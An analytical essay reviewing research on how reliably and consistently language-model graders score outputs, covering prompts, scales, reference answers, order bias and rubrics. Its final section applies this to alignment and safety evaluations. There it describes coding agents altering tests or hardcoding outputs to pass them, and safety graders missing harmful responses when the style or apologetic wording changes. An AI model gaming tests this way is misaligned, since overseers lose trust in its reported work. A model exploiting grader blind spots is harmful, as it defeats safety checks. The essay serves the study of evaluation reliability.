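All three features mattered more for toxicity, as the hypothesis predicts. For the response scale, this was mainly because one of the four scales suited toxicity badly. On a scale from −3 to 3, zero usually means "neutral", but a neutral sentence belongs in the middle of the range for sentiment and at the bottom for toxicity. A grader that gave a harmless sentence a 0 would have rated it as moderately toxic. When that scale is excluded, the choice of scale mattered about as little for toxicity as for sentiment.

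Adding detail to the prompt made almost no difference for sentiment. For toxicity, moving from the bare instruction to the long guide reduced the average error per sentence from 0.68 to 0.50. It also brought the designs closer together. The worst toxicity design was off by 0.76 points on average with the bare instruction, and the worst with the long guide was off by 0.29. The corresponding figures for sentiment were 0.19 and 0.20.

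This fits the prediction that a more precise definition should make judgments on a disputed criterion more stable. But the long guide also described each point on the scale and gave scored examples, so it may have worked by showing graders how to use the scale. The example scores came from human annotators, so the guide showed graders how those people rate toxicity as well as what the word means. Giving some graders the definition and others the scored examples could separate these explanations.

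The experiment largely rules out missing information as an explanation, since each grader saw the whole sentence. That makes it better evidence about disputed criteria than most comparisons between tasks. But it compares only one sharper criterion with one vaguer one, and on different sentences. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also left out the most toxic sentences to protect the annotators, which narrowed the range of toxicity and may have lowered human agreement on it.

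The graders agreed about individual sentences almost as well on toxicity as on sentiment, although people disagreed more about toxicity. Across the 120 designs, alpha was 0.96 for toxicity and 0.97 for sentiment. Perhaps the models judge toxicity similarly because their training was similar. Whatever the reason, agreement among models is poor evidence that a criterion is clear.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that graders are broadly reliable, but that design choices matter more as tasks become more subjective. The claim of reliability seems fair for this use. Averaged over all the sentences, a typical design was off by 0.11 points on the 7-point scale. Even on toxicity, where a typical design was off by 0.16, the graders did far better than two widely used toxicity classifiers, which were off by 0.82 and 1.03. But a shift of a few tenths of a point could reverse a comparison between two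 chatbots that differ by less.

The choice of model largely determined whether scores were too high or too low, and no model was consistently the most accurate. For toxicity, GLM-5.3 agreed best with the human ratings in four of the twelve combinations of prompt and scale, but ranked ninth of ten in two others. Averaging three designs that used different models reduced the typical deviation by about 35%.

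### Right and wrong answers

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the ten models mark 600 answers to questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a very hard test in many subjects. The graders saw the verified answer to each question and only had to say whether the proposed one was correct. Their accuracy averaged 96.5% across 60 designs, which varied the model, the prompt and the amount of reasoning.

Changing the model reversed 36.5% of verdicts on 47 "ambiguous" answers, compared with 4.1% across all 600. Much of this contrast follows from how Vaugrante and Hagendorff sorted the answers, so it is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it appears. They classed an answer as ambiguous when fewer than 90% of the designs agreed on it. If more than 10% of designs dissent from the majority, two designs chosen at random must disagree more than 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). For the 429 answers on which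 every design agreed, the rate must be zero.

Graders might well disagree because those 47 answers are unclear, but they might also disagree because some models make mistakes on hard material. To find out which explanation is right, people would have to label the answers as clear or unclear without seeing the graders' verdicts.

The prompts provide better evidence of a disputed criterion. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81% of the graders' errors with the bare instruction and 52% with the long guide, though overall accuracy barely changed.

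The long guide told graders to check that the reasoning behind a correct result was sound, and to fail an answer that contained a critical error. That settled whether a right result with faulty working is a correct answer, a question the bare instruction left open and on which people can reasonably disagree. On 124 answers where at least 90% of the designs agreed but not all of them did, GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy fell from 99.6% with the bare instruction to 83.5% with the long guide. In every error, it rejected an answer that the majority had accepted.

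Even a question with a verified answer can include a disputed criterion, and changing the prompt can change which question the grader answers. If the verdict changes as a result, that isn't strictly judgment instability, because the new instruction is relevant to the verdict.

### Repeat runs on different tasks

*Rating Roulette* compares graders with themselves on several tasks. Three open-weight models judged each case three times with the same prompt and settings. In one task, they decided whether a summary was factually consistent with its source. In another, they chose the better of two chatbot conversations from MT-Bench. Alpha here measures each grader's agreement with itself:

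| Grader | Factual consistency of a summary | Better conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

All three graders were steadier on the factual question, as the hypothesis predicts. But the conversation task also has more turns, allows three verdicts instead of two, and may include pairs that are hard to choose between. The researchers acknowledge that they have not compared these tasks with more objective ones to measure how much subjectivity contributes to the instability.

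A fairer comparison keeps the texts the same and changes only the criterion. SummEval, a collection of news summaries, allows this because people rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. In *Rating Roulette*, the model graders agreed with themselves least on fluency, whereas human experts agreed with each other least on relevance. The experts' alpha was 0.80 for factual consistency, 0.59 for fluency and 0.40 for relevance. If vague criteria made the graders unstable, we would expect them to be least consistent on relevance.

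Gupta and Kumar (2026) suggest in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* that the fluency result likely arises because nearly all of the summaries are fluent. This leaves little real difference for a grader to detect, which by itself lowers alpha.

Gupta and Kumar tested four models on 240 of these summaries. For each model and criterion, they calculated how wide a range around the grader's score must be to include the human score at least 90% of the time. A score is very informative if its range covers a single point and nearly useless if it covers all five.

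| Criterion | Alpha among human experts | Average width of the range around a grader's score |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.40 | 3.0 points |
| Fluency | 0.59 | 4.9 points |
| Factual consistency | 0.80 | 4.8 points |

The graders came closest to human scores on the criterion that divided the experts most. Agreement with humans measures validity rather than stability, so this doesn't directly contradict the idea that vague criteria make judgments unstable. But Gupta and Kumar found the same pattern when they looked for contradictory cycles in the graders' own choices, where a grader prefers summary A to B, B to C and C to A. Cycles appeared in the largest shares of articles when the graders judged fluency and factual consistency. The highest share was two thirds, for Llama's judgments of fluency.

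That maximum overstates the inconsistency because an article counted if even one of the 56 possible groups of three among its eight summaries formed a cycle. A grader choosing at random between each pair would produce about 14 cycles per article. On coherence, the criterion for which Gupta and Kumar give full figures, the graders averaged between 0.4 and 2.3.

Whether a summary matches its source is usually a well-defined question, but the grader has to compare many details to answer it. Gupta and Kumar suggest that models of this size make these comparisons inconsistently. If so, judging factual consistency is like answering a question about a fact the grader doesn't know, in that a correct answer exists but the grader doesn't reliably find it.

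Yagubyan's flip rates don't follow the split between objective and subjective tasks either. Both graders flipped less than 5% of the time on knowledge questions and on roleplay, but 39% and 22% of the time on coding. Yagubyan groups coding and reasoning with the subjective tasks, and knowledge and roleplay with the factual or well-defined ones. I would reverse at least roleplay and coding, because running a program can show whether it works, while no test can show which of two portrayals of a character is more convincing.

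These results are tentative because each category has only two to four questions. The differences between categories were not statistically significant for either grader. Category accounted for about 31% of the variation in flip rates, but sorting 29 questions into ten categories at random could account for as much as 32% on average. Yagubyan also divides the questions into easy and hard, but defines "hard" by the flip rate, so the finding that graders flip more on hard questions is circular.

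### The order of two answers

Order bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of its position, was among the first problems researchers found in model graders. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an influential study, found that most graders favoured the first answer. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports later findings that the favoured position differs between models. The usual test is to swap the two answers and see whether the grader still picks the same one.

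Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, tested 15 graders on 22 tasks and found that the gap in quality between two answers strongly affected order bias, while the length of the text had only a weak effect. This fits the explanation that order matters mainly when little else separates the answers. Such close calls can occur under both sharp and vague criteria, since two proofs that differ in one line can be close in merit, as can two essays.

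The graders in the 2023 study always declared a tie when the two answers were identical. This is a special case, because a grader can recognise identical texts without judging their quality but can't do the same for two different answers of nearly equal merit.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compares preferences and facts more directly. It tested 16 graders for order effects on MT-Bench, where the labels record which conversation human experts preferred, and on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. When the order was swapped, the median grader changed its verdict in 9% of cases on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. Agreement between repeated runs was also slightly lower on JudgeBench, at 0.911 compared with 0.943 on MT-Bench. The graders were thus less stable on the task with right answers, the opposite of what a simple version of the hypothesis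 predicts.

The differences between graders suggest why. The next table shows the three graders whose verdicts became most sensitive to order on JudgeBench and two whose verdicts became less sensitive. The last column gives their agreement with the correct answers (Cohen's kappa).

| Grader | Flip rate on JudgeBench divided by flip rate on MT-Bench | Kappa on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.3 | 0.28 |
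| GPT-4o-mini | 3.0 | 0.33 |
| GLM-5 | 2.4 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

Of the 21 models in the study, the two graders that became steadier also agreed best with the correct answers. A grader that can work out which answer is right has no need to rely on the answer's position, so the existence of a right answer steadies only graders that can identify it. We would expect this if instability depends on what the grader knows, and it matches Owusu and Feldman's finding that anchors shifted confident models less.

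These five graders are the extremes, so the pattern may be weaker across all 16. JudgeBench also covers mathematics and coding, and Norman and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could. With reasoning on, weaker graders might find more of the right answers and flip less. Wrong answers on JudgeBench may also look very similar to the right ones, which would make those cases close calls too.

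Norman and colleagues also show that a grader needs more than one kind of stability test, because rerunning the same prompt doesn't reveal order bias. Of the 21 graders in the study, Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat reliability (0.992) but also the largest order bias. When the answers are swapped, the first position should receive half of the verdicts overall, but its share was 19 percentage points away from half. The grader's kappa on JudgeBench was only 0.29.

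### Stable verdicts and changing reasons

A grader can give the same verdict every time but justify it differently. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) tested this on 320 human resources texts. Four models wrote performance reviews and career statements from invented profiles, and the same four models then graded them by answering yes-or-no questions. Some questions were objective, such as whether a review stayed within 200 words, and others were subjective, such as whether its tone was constructive.

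The graders answered each question up to 90 times at temperature 0. Their verdicts matched more than 99% of the time for both objective and subjective questions. On the career statements, agreement was slightly higher for subjective questions (99.99%) than for objective ones (99.30%).

Shergadwala then grouped the justifications by similarity and measured the share that fell into the largest group:

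| Question about the text | Kind | Justifications in the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| Is the review within 200 words? | Objective | 19% |
| Does the career statement meet its word limit? | Objective | 30% |
| Does the review use active voice? | Objective | 82% |
| Does the review include a required phrase? | Objective | 99% |
| Is the career statement action-oriented? | Subjective | 35% |
| Does the review avoid corporate jargon? | Subjective | 76% |
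| Does the career statement have a punchy slogan? | Subjective | 83% |

The two kinds overlap almost completely. The least stable justifications concerned the number of words in a text, which has an objective answer. The graders could not count reliably, so they might report 185 words on one run and 192 on another. In effect, they don't know the word count even though the whole text is in the prompt. They gave much steadier reasons when they could quote a phrase.

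Shergadwala explains the results by how tightly the question limits the evidence a grader can cite. A required phrase is either in the text or not, but an action-oriented statement may contain a dozen suitable verbs. This explanation seems better than a split between objective and subjective questions, but the percentages are not fully comparable. If a grader gives two different word counts for the same text, at least one is wrong, whereas a grader that cites "lead" on one run and "transform" on the next has not contradicted itself. Shergadwala's strict method may also have counted some paraphrases as different reasons.

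The stable verdicts are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. Counts of 185 and 192 are both below 200, so the grader's counting error didn't change its verdict. The models had also written the texts to meet these requirements, so most verdicts were probably an easy "yes". A harder test would use reviews of 195 to 205 words and reviews with just enough jargon to divide human readers. If verdicts on both became unstable, closeness to the boundary would be the likely cause. If only the jargon verdicts did, the vague criterion would be a better explanation.

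## What happens when a reference standard is supplied

Comparisons between tasks don't show whether a missing standard causes instability. A better test is to add a standard while keeping the cases and graders the same. If the hypothesis is right, verdicts should become more consistent. They may also become more accurate, but that is a separate result, and several experiments measured only consistency or only accuracy.

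A reference standard can specify the answer, as an exam's answer key does. It can specify the criterion, as a rubric does when it states what counts as a good argument. Or it can specify the scale, as sample essays do when one is marked 6 and another 7. Many rubrics do all three, so an experiment that adds a whole rubric doesn't show which part helped.

### Supplying the answer

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six model graders mark the same answers to twelve open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, with and without parts of the rubric. When the graders had the official answer and a list of criteria, the reliability of their marks was 0.880, where 1 means it makes no difference who does the marking. Without the criteria, it was 0.888. With neither, it fell to 0.628, and the marks rose by about 7% of the maximum.

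The fall in reliability is good evidence that the missing answer caused the disagreement, because nothing else changed. But part of the fall came from a narrower spread of marks, since reliability falls when marks bunch together. On the questions that had separated good answers from bad ones, the graders' marks were now only 68% as spread out. The narrower spread alone would have lowered reliability to about 0.77. The rest of the fall suggests that the graders also disagreed more.

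Repeat marking was misleading. The graders' marks varied least between repeats on a separate group of six questions for which the exam boards had published at most an official answer. The graders gave nearly every answer to those questions the same mark, so their marks could easily match from one repeat to the next.

In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) measured repeat agreement and accuracy on the same task. They wrote 755 questions about a type of solar cell, such as what the median efficiency is for cells made in a certain way, and computed the correct answers from a database of 45,441 devices. Claude Opus 5.5 then graded 4,530 answers from six AI systems.

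| What the grader saw besides the question and answer | Same verdict when regrading | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Kappa with the computed truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer key | 99.7% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.982 |
| The material the system had retrieved | 97.7% | 8.9% | 33.2% | 0.576 |
| Nothing | 97.3% | 11.1% | 30.7% | 0.557 |

The key improved both stability and accuracy, but by very different amounts. Without it, about 15% of the grader's verdicts were wrong, but only about 3% changed when it graded a sample again. A developer who checked only repeat agreement would have had little reason to suspect that so many verdicts were wrong.

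The retrieved material hardly helped the grader because eight passages can't establish a median over hundreds of articles. Its errors cancelled out in the total score, so with this material it reported that 20.8% of the answers were correct, close to the true figure of 20.4%. Weaker graders did much worse. Without the answer key, Qwen3-14B gave its highest score to the system that had no access to the literature and answered only 4.2% of the questions correctly.

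An answer key should matter most to a grader that can't work out the answer itself. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels* with questions on mathematics, reasoning and finance. They showed GPT-4o one correct and one incorrect answer to each question and asked which was more correct. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with human labels (kappa), split by whether it had answered the question correctly itself.

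| Reference answer in the prompt | Questions GPT-4o got right | Questions GPT-4o got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Written by GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Written by a person | 0.86 | 0.80 |

On questions that GPT-4o could answer, its own solution helped nearly as much as a human one, but on the others only the human solution helped. This fits the earlier finding that a right answer makes judgments more stable only for graders who can identify it. With a human reference, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B also graded single answers better than GPT-4o did without one (kappa of 0.63 compared with 0.48).

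These figures may overstate how well the human references work, because the people who labelled the answers had seen the same solutions. They also measure stability and accuracy together. Krumdick and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdict changed, so some of the improvement may come from weaker order bias.

*LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) found that model graders in three languages gave credit for wrong answers when they had no reference answer. Adding the reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the new verdicts generally matched those of human annotators on a sample. These reversals show that a steady verdict given without a reference may still be wrong, though they are not themselves instances of judgment instability.

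People still disagree when they have an answer key. The three annotators in *No Free Labels* had the solutions but were unanimous on only 54% of items. They had to fail a response if any part of it was wrong, and they could answer "not sure". In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers graded answers to legal questions using the official answers and the relevant documents. Their kappa was 0.88, although the task did not require legal expertise. Neither study had the same people grade without the key, so we can't tell how much disagreement it removed.

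### Does a reference answer act as an anchor?

A reference answer should influence the grader, so its pull is a problem only when it is wrong or gets too much weight.

Krumdick and colleagues tested wrong references by editing the human solutions to look the same but reach a false result. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, graders' agreement with human labels (kappa) was 0.69 with the correct solution, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the false one. The graders mostly erred by rejecting correct answers. Supplying a solution to a different question did no harm compared with giving none (kappa 0.50). Irrelevant text in the prompt therefore isn't enough to mislead a grader, just as people are less affected by anchors that measure something else.

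This matters in practice because reference answers often contain mistakes. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent.

However, graders don't always follow the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with false ones and told graders to mark answers against whatever reference they received. On science questions, using a randomly chosen false reference reduced GPT-4o's accuracy at this task from 98.5% to 49.8%, but GPT-5's only from 97.6% to 95.3%. GPT-4o often rejected answers that matched the reference exactly.

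When the false reference matched the answer the grader would have given anyway, the problem almost disappeared, as the precision-weighted model would predict. Lee and colleagues count ignoring a false reference as an error, whereas *No Free Labels* counts following one as an error. Developers who have carefully checked their reference answers want a grader that follows them, but those who haven't may prefer one that can overrule them.

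A correct reference can also mislead if it is only one of many good answers. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to find false sentences in summaries of news articles. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the model's success rates on false and correct sentences, so guessing scores 0.5.

| What the grader saw besides the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences it flagged as false |
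|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
| A good reference summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| The article | 0.769 | 31% |
| The article and the reference summary | 0.618 | 70% |

Suppose an article about a flood reports both the number of deaths and the cost of repairs, and the reference summary mentions only the deaths. A summary that gives the cost is accurate, but a grader that checks it against the reference will find no support for that figure. Kumar and colleagues suspect that graders rely on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching an article, but they didn't test that explanation. They used one grader and one set of articles, though two further runs gave nearly the same results.

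On questions with a single correct answer, the reference raised balanced accuracy by about 0.05, even when the grader already had the relevant facts. So a reference answer is most useful where the ground truth is already well defined, and it can do harm on the open-ended tasks where developers most lack a standard.

Human graders face a similar risk when they check a machine's work. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites an experiment by Agudo and colleagues (2024) in which people who saw a system's verdict before forming their own usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong. A developer who wants to use human verdicts to test a model grader should therefore collect them before showing people the model's verdicts.

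### Fixing the scale

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), twelve models rated single answers without a reference. Their overall ratings varied between runs and clustered near the top of the scale.

One remedy is to use a grading scale with fewer points. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) reports that agreement between people and model graders rose from about 0.55 to 0.73 when the graders could no longer award partial credit. But random guessing would score about 0.33 with three equally common labels and 0.50 with two. Agreement still improves if we rescale the figures so that guessing counts as 0, from about 0.32 to 0.46. However, a grader with only two labels can't record that an answer was half right.

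Another remedy is to replace scores with comparisons. In comparative judgement, a marker sees two essays at a time and chooses the better one. A statistical model then gives each essay a position on a scale, so that if two essays stand at *a* and *b*, the probability that a marker prefers the first is

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-b)}}$$

If two essays are 1.1 units apart, markers should prefer the better one about 75% of the time. No marker has to decide what a 6 means. A harsh marker who would give two essays 50 and 58 makes the same choice as a lenient one who would give them 62 and 70.

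Comparison doesn't remove disagreement about what makes an essay good, and it may help little when the scale is already well described. In the 2014 NeurIPS review scores, for example, correcting for how harsh or lenient each reviewer generally is would raise the expected correlation between two reviewers only from 0.46 to 0.50. The gain should be much larger on a scale with no fixed points, such as dollars of punitive damages.

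A before-and-after test of comparative judgement should also give comparison and scoring the same number of judgments, or the same amount of the markers' time. If markers compare each essay with twenty others but score it only once, the comparisons will look more reliable simply because they average over more judgments.

### Spelling out the criterion

In Lin's experiment, written criteria added no measurable benefit once graders had the official answer. This is only weak evidence about tasks with no official answer, where graders have to rely more on written criteria.

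Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, ran the most direct test of a disputed criterion. Five model graders scored news summaries from SummEval for qualities such as coherence and relevance. Han and Kim split the rubric into separate clauses and found the ones the graders disagreed on most. They had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite those clauses more clearly, sometimes with examples of a pass and a fail. As a control, they had it rewrite the same number of other clauses.

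Krippendorff's alpha among the graders was 0.556 before any rewriting, 0.572 after the control rewrites and 0.646 after the rewrites of contested clauses. The graders had evidently been reading the contested clauses differently, as the hypothesis predicts. Examples alone don't explain the gain, because more of the control clauses had them.

However, the graders' scores moved no closer to those of human experts. Compared with the original rubric, the correlation with expert ratings changed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). Scores varied less across repeat runs for two small models but more for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, the rewrites didn't raise alpha by 0.05, the minimum meaningful effect Han and Kim had set in advance.

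One possible reason is that the editing model settled each ambiguity without knowing how the experts had read the clause. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes a method that also settles how each criterion should be read, but requires graders to cite evidence from the text and aligns their scores with human scoring. It improved agreement with people in most of the settings tested. Because the method changes several things at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the clearer criteria.

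A definition may also fail because the grader ignores it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that models often apply their own idea of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt. Researchers also don't always supply the right definition. The paper found that only one of three papers that used model graders to judge fluency in SummEval included the definition that the human annotators had received.

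Narrow yes-or-no criteria can make a grader very consistent. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5 checked 30 responses against detailed rubrics five times and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of 510 items. Human experts agreed less in *PRBench* (2025), where two experts checking AI responses to professional tasks had a kappa of 0.589 on whether a response met each criterion. Neither result has a matching figure for overall scores, so they don't show how much the rubrics helped.

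### Agreement by decree

The main objection to these experiments is that anyone can make graders agree by choosing a criterion that is easy to apply. Suppose two teachers disagree about how well students argue, and the school tells them to award one mark for each source an essay cites. One student cites nine sources, most of them irrelevant, and another builds a careful argument on two. Both teachers now give the first essay 9 and the second 2, so they agree perfectly but are no longer measuring the quality of the argument.

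Something similar may happen with less absurd rubrics. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) describes two rubrics for judging an AI assistant's hints. Both should have measured the same quality, but their scores for identical hints correlated at only 0.127. Random variation can't explain this, since a grader that scored the same items twice agreed with itself at 0.672. One rubric also gave higher scores to hints written without access to the assistant's memory, whereas human evaluators preferred those written with it.

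Graders that use the same rubric can make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one grader made 92 errors on medical conversations. Three other models repeated its wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if the graders had erred independently. A majority vote offers little protection against shared errors.

Agreement among graders doesn't establish that they are right. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai bar exam answer to which three human examiners gave 1, 7 and 8 points. The examiner who gave 1 point objected that the candidate had left out the decisive section of the law. Three models identified the same omission but gave 5.5, 6 and 5.5, because they all placed the answer in a tier for correct conclusions with acceptable reasoning. The examiners disagreed about how many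 points to deduct for the omission, and the models' agreement on a tier doesn't show that the harsh examiner was wrong.

The best reply to the objection is that people can inspect an explicit criterion and argue about it. A parent who reads the citation rule can point to the essay with nine irrelevant sources, but has much less to work with if the teacher says only that it "felt like a 7". In the solar cell benchmark, for example, Han and colleagues computed their key from recorded efficiencies, some of which came from cells tested under indoor light, where the figures aren't comparable. Because the key was explicit, they could trace the problem to six of the 755 answers and check that leaving them out barely changed the results.

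Fixing a criterion can also be a legitimate decision. If a school wants to reward the use of sources, counting relevant citations may be part of what it means by a good essay, and agreement with other teachers' overall impressions is then the wrong test. The same applies to Han and Kim's result, because the human experts' reading of "relevance" isn't the only reasonable one. But they used a model to rewrite the text more clearly, and nobody had decided that the model's reading was the one they wanted.

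Being able to inspect a rubric helps only if someone tests it on answers whose quality they know independently. Lin included blank answer sheets, which scored zero every time, and the official answers, which averaged 99% of full marks. The citation rule would pass the first test, since a blank page cites nothing, but would fail the second on an excellent essay with only two sources.

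## Which alignment evaluations can be trusted

An alignment evaluation tests whether an AI system behaves as its developers or users intend. Sometimes a program can score the behavior, such as by checking whether a coding agent changed the tests it was supposed to pass. More often, a model grader applies a written rule, such as a ban on giving certain kinds of help. Other evaluations measure deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or good character, which have no agreed definition, and a questionnaire about a model's values may have no right answers. If instability concentrates where the ground truth is poorly defined, evaluations should become less trustworthy in roughly that order, and developers should rely mainly on those with clearly defined targets.

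### Outcomes a program can check

Suppose a developer gives a coding agent a faulty program and a set of tests, then compares the test files before and after the agent's work to see whether it altered them. The comparison gives the same result every time and involves no prompt whose wording could matter, and any two programmers would agree on the answer.

The rate of tampering is still uncertain, because the agent behaves differently from run to run. If it alters the tests in 3 of 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 0.6% to 8.5%. The agent's instructions may also affect the rate, since "make the tests pass" gives it more reason to edit the tests than "fix the bug" does.

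Validity is the harder problem. One agent may correct a test that really was wrong, which the user might welcome. Another may leave the tests alone and write a program that works only on the tests' examples. If the tests check that 2 + 3 gives 5 and 4 + 4 gives 8, the program returns 5 and 8 for those inputs without doing any addition. The file comparison flags the first agent for changing a test and clears the second, although only the second cheated. The developer can catch this trick with hidden tests that use other numbers, but each new check covers only the tricks someone has thought of.

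### Written rules applied by a grader

A developer can have a model grade transcripts of an agent's work against a rule, to catch behaviour that nobody listed in advance. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the research organisation RAND that tests such graders on cases with a known verdict. The researchers took transcripts from AgentHarm, a benchmark of whether agents carry out harmful requests. A model edited 16 transcripts so that they broke the grading rule and 16 so that they satisfied it, and people reviewed the edits.

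| Grader | Violations missed, out of 16 | Compliant transcripts flagged, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 1 |

The differences between these graders could easily be due to chance. But all four made mistakes even though they had a written rule and the whole transcript.

Dev and colleagues also tested graders on single responses from two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and FORTRESS, and on student essays scored from 1 to 6. Averaged over all the tests, each grader gave the expected verdict 61–74% of the time on HarmBench, 63–79% on FORTRESS and 37–53% on the essays. Dev and colleagues conclude that graders are robust on the safety benchmarks and fragile on the essays, which would fit the hypothesis, but graders no longer look worse on the essays, the vaguer task, after a correction for chance. A yes-or-no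 verdict is much easier to guess than a score from 1 to 6. Assuming every answer is equally common, the corrected averages are about 0.30 for HarmBench, 0.41 for FORTRESS and 0.37 for the essays.

The formatting results also need a baseline. On HarmBench, graders gave the expected verdict on only 68% of exact copies of the original responses, compared with 50–62% of responses with changed spacing or indentation and 72% of paraphrases. The baseline is this low because the test counts any verdict that differs from the expected one as a failure, even if the grader's verdict never changed. On FORTRESS, the figures were 83% for exact copies, 73–83% for reformatted responses and 58% for paraphrases. Each test had too few responses to show whether graders are generally more sensitive to layout or to wording.

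*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that compares safety graders with people. The researchers collected 6,642 human labels on four models' responses to harmful requests, most of them after attempts to get around the models' safeguards. Labellers rated responses from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or higher counted as harmful. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the labelling assignments, they agreed on whether the response was harmful in 95% of them, so people could apply the rule fairly consistently.

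Four specialised graders did little better than a coin toss, on average, at telling harmful responses from harmless ones in a set with equal numbers of each. On responses to plain requests, the HarmBench grader's accuracy ranged from 45% for one model to 58% for another. Moving the cut-off for "harmful" would not have helped much. For one of the models, a grader called JailJudge scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the type of attack.

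These figures come from responses that are hard to grade. To save effort, people labelled only responses that another grader had already flagged, and by the paper's counts 1,437 of them, or 22%, were harmful. This left out most of the plain refusals, which any grader would get right. If 900 of 1,000 responses are plain refusals and a grader is right on 55% of the rest, its overall accuracy is 95.5%, so a developer could truthfully report 95.5% and a critic 55% for the same grader. The lower figure matters more for reported success rates, because the flagged responses count as successes and refusals don't.

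Part of the disagreement may also come from the rule itself. The labellers counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. A grader that looks for usable instructions would reach different verdicts without misreading anything. So a written rule can still contain a disputed criterion, in this case whether useless help counts as harm.

Agreement among the graders did not mean they were right. On several requests they were almost unanimous and consistently wrong, and a grader usually misjudged a response when all the others did.

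A grader's small error rate also adds up over repeated attempts. Many evaluations count an attack as successful if the grader flags any of the responses it produces. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and the attacker tries 100 times, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, even if the model never does anything harmful. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, the attack with the highest reported success rate relied on many attempts, and it had the lowest success rate after they corrected for false alarms.

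Graders also respond to style. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) found that small changes, such as changes to a response's style, raised by up to 24 percentage points the share of harmful responses that a safety grader missed. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) asked 11 model graders which source of content was safer and found that apologetic wording alone could skew their preferences by up to 98%. Larger models weren't consistently more robust, and panels of several models reduced the problem without removing it. An apology doesn't make dangerous advice less dangerous, so the effect of apologetic wording is a large context effect on a question that seems fairly well defined.

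Evaluations also have weak points other than the grader. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) divides safety evaluation into three stages and argues that bias and noise enter at various points in the process.

### How grading errors distort rare behaviour

Suppose a grader misjudges 10% of the answers that break a rule and 10% of those that don't. One model breaks the rule in 2% of its answers and another in 1%. Among 1,000 answers from the first model, the grader catches 18 of the 20 violations but also flags 98 of the 980 harmless answers. The reported rate is therefore 11.6%, and about five in six of the flags are false. Among 1,000 answers from the second model, the grader flags 9 violations and 99 harmless answers, so the reported rate is 10.8%.

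The first model misbehaves twice as often as the second, but its reported rate is only 7% higher. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, a developer would need about 24,000 answers from each model with this grader, compared with about 2,300 with a perfect one.

If we know the error rates, we can undo the distortion. Let *t* be the true rate of violations and *r* the reported rate. Let *h* be the share of real violations that the grader flags, and *f* the share of harmless answers that it flags. Then

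$$r = t\,h + (1-t)\,f \qquad\text{and so}\qquad t = \frac{r - f}{h - f}$$

For the first model, (0.116 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) gives the correct 0.02, and for the second, 0.008/0.80 gives 0.01. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) calls this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 correction for imperfect tests. The denominator, *h* − *f*, also measures the grader's quality. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags harmless and harmful answers equally often, which makes correction impossible.

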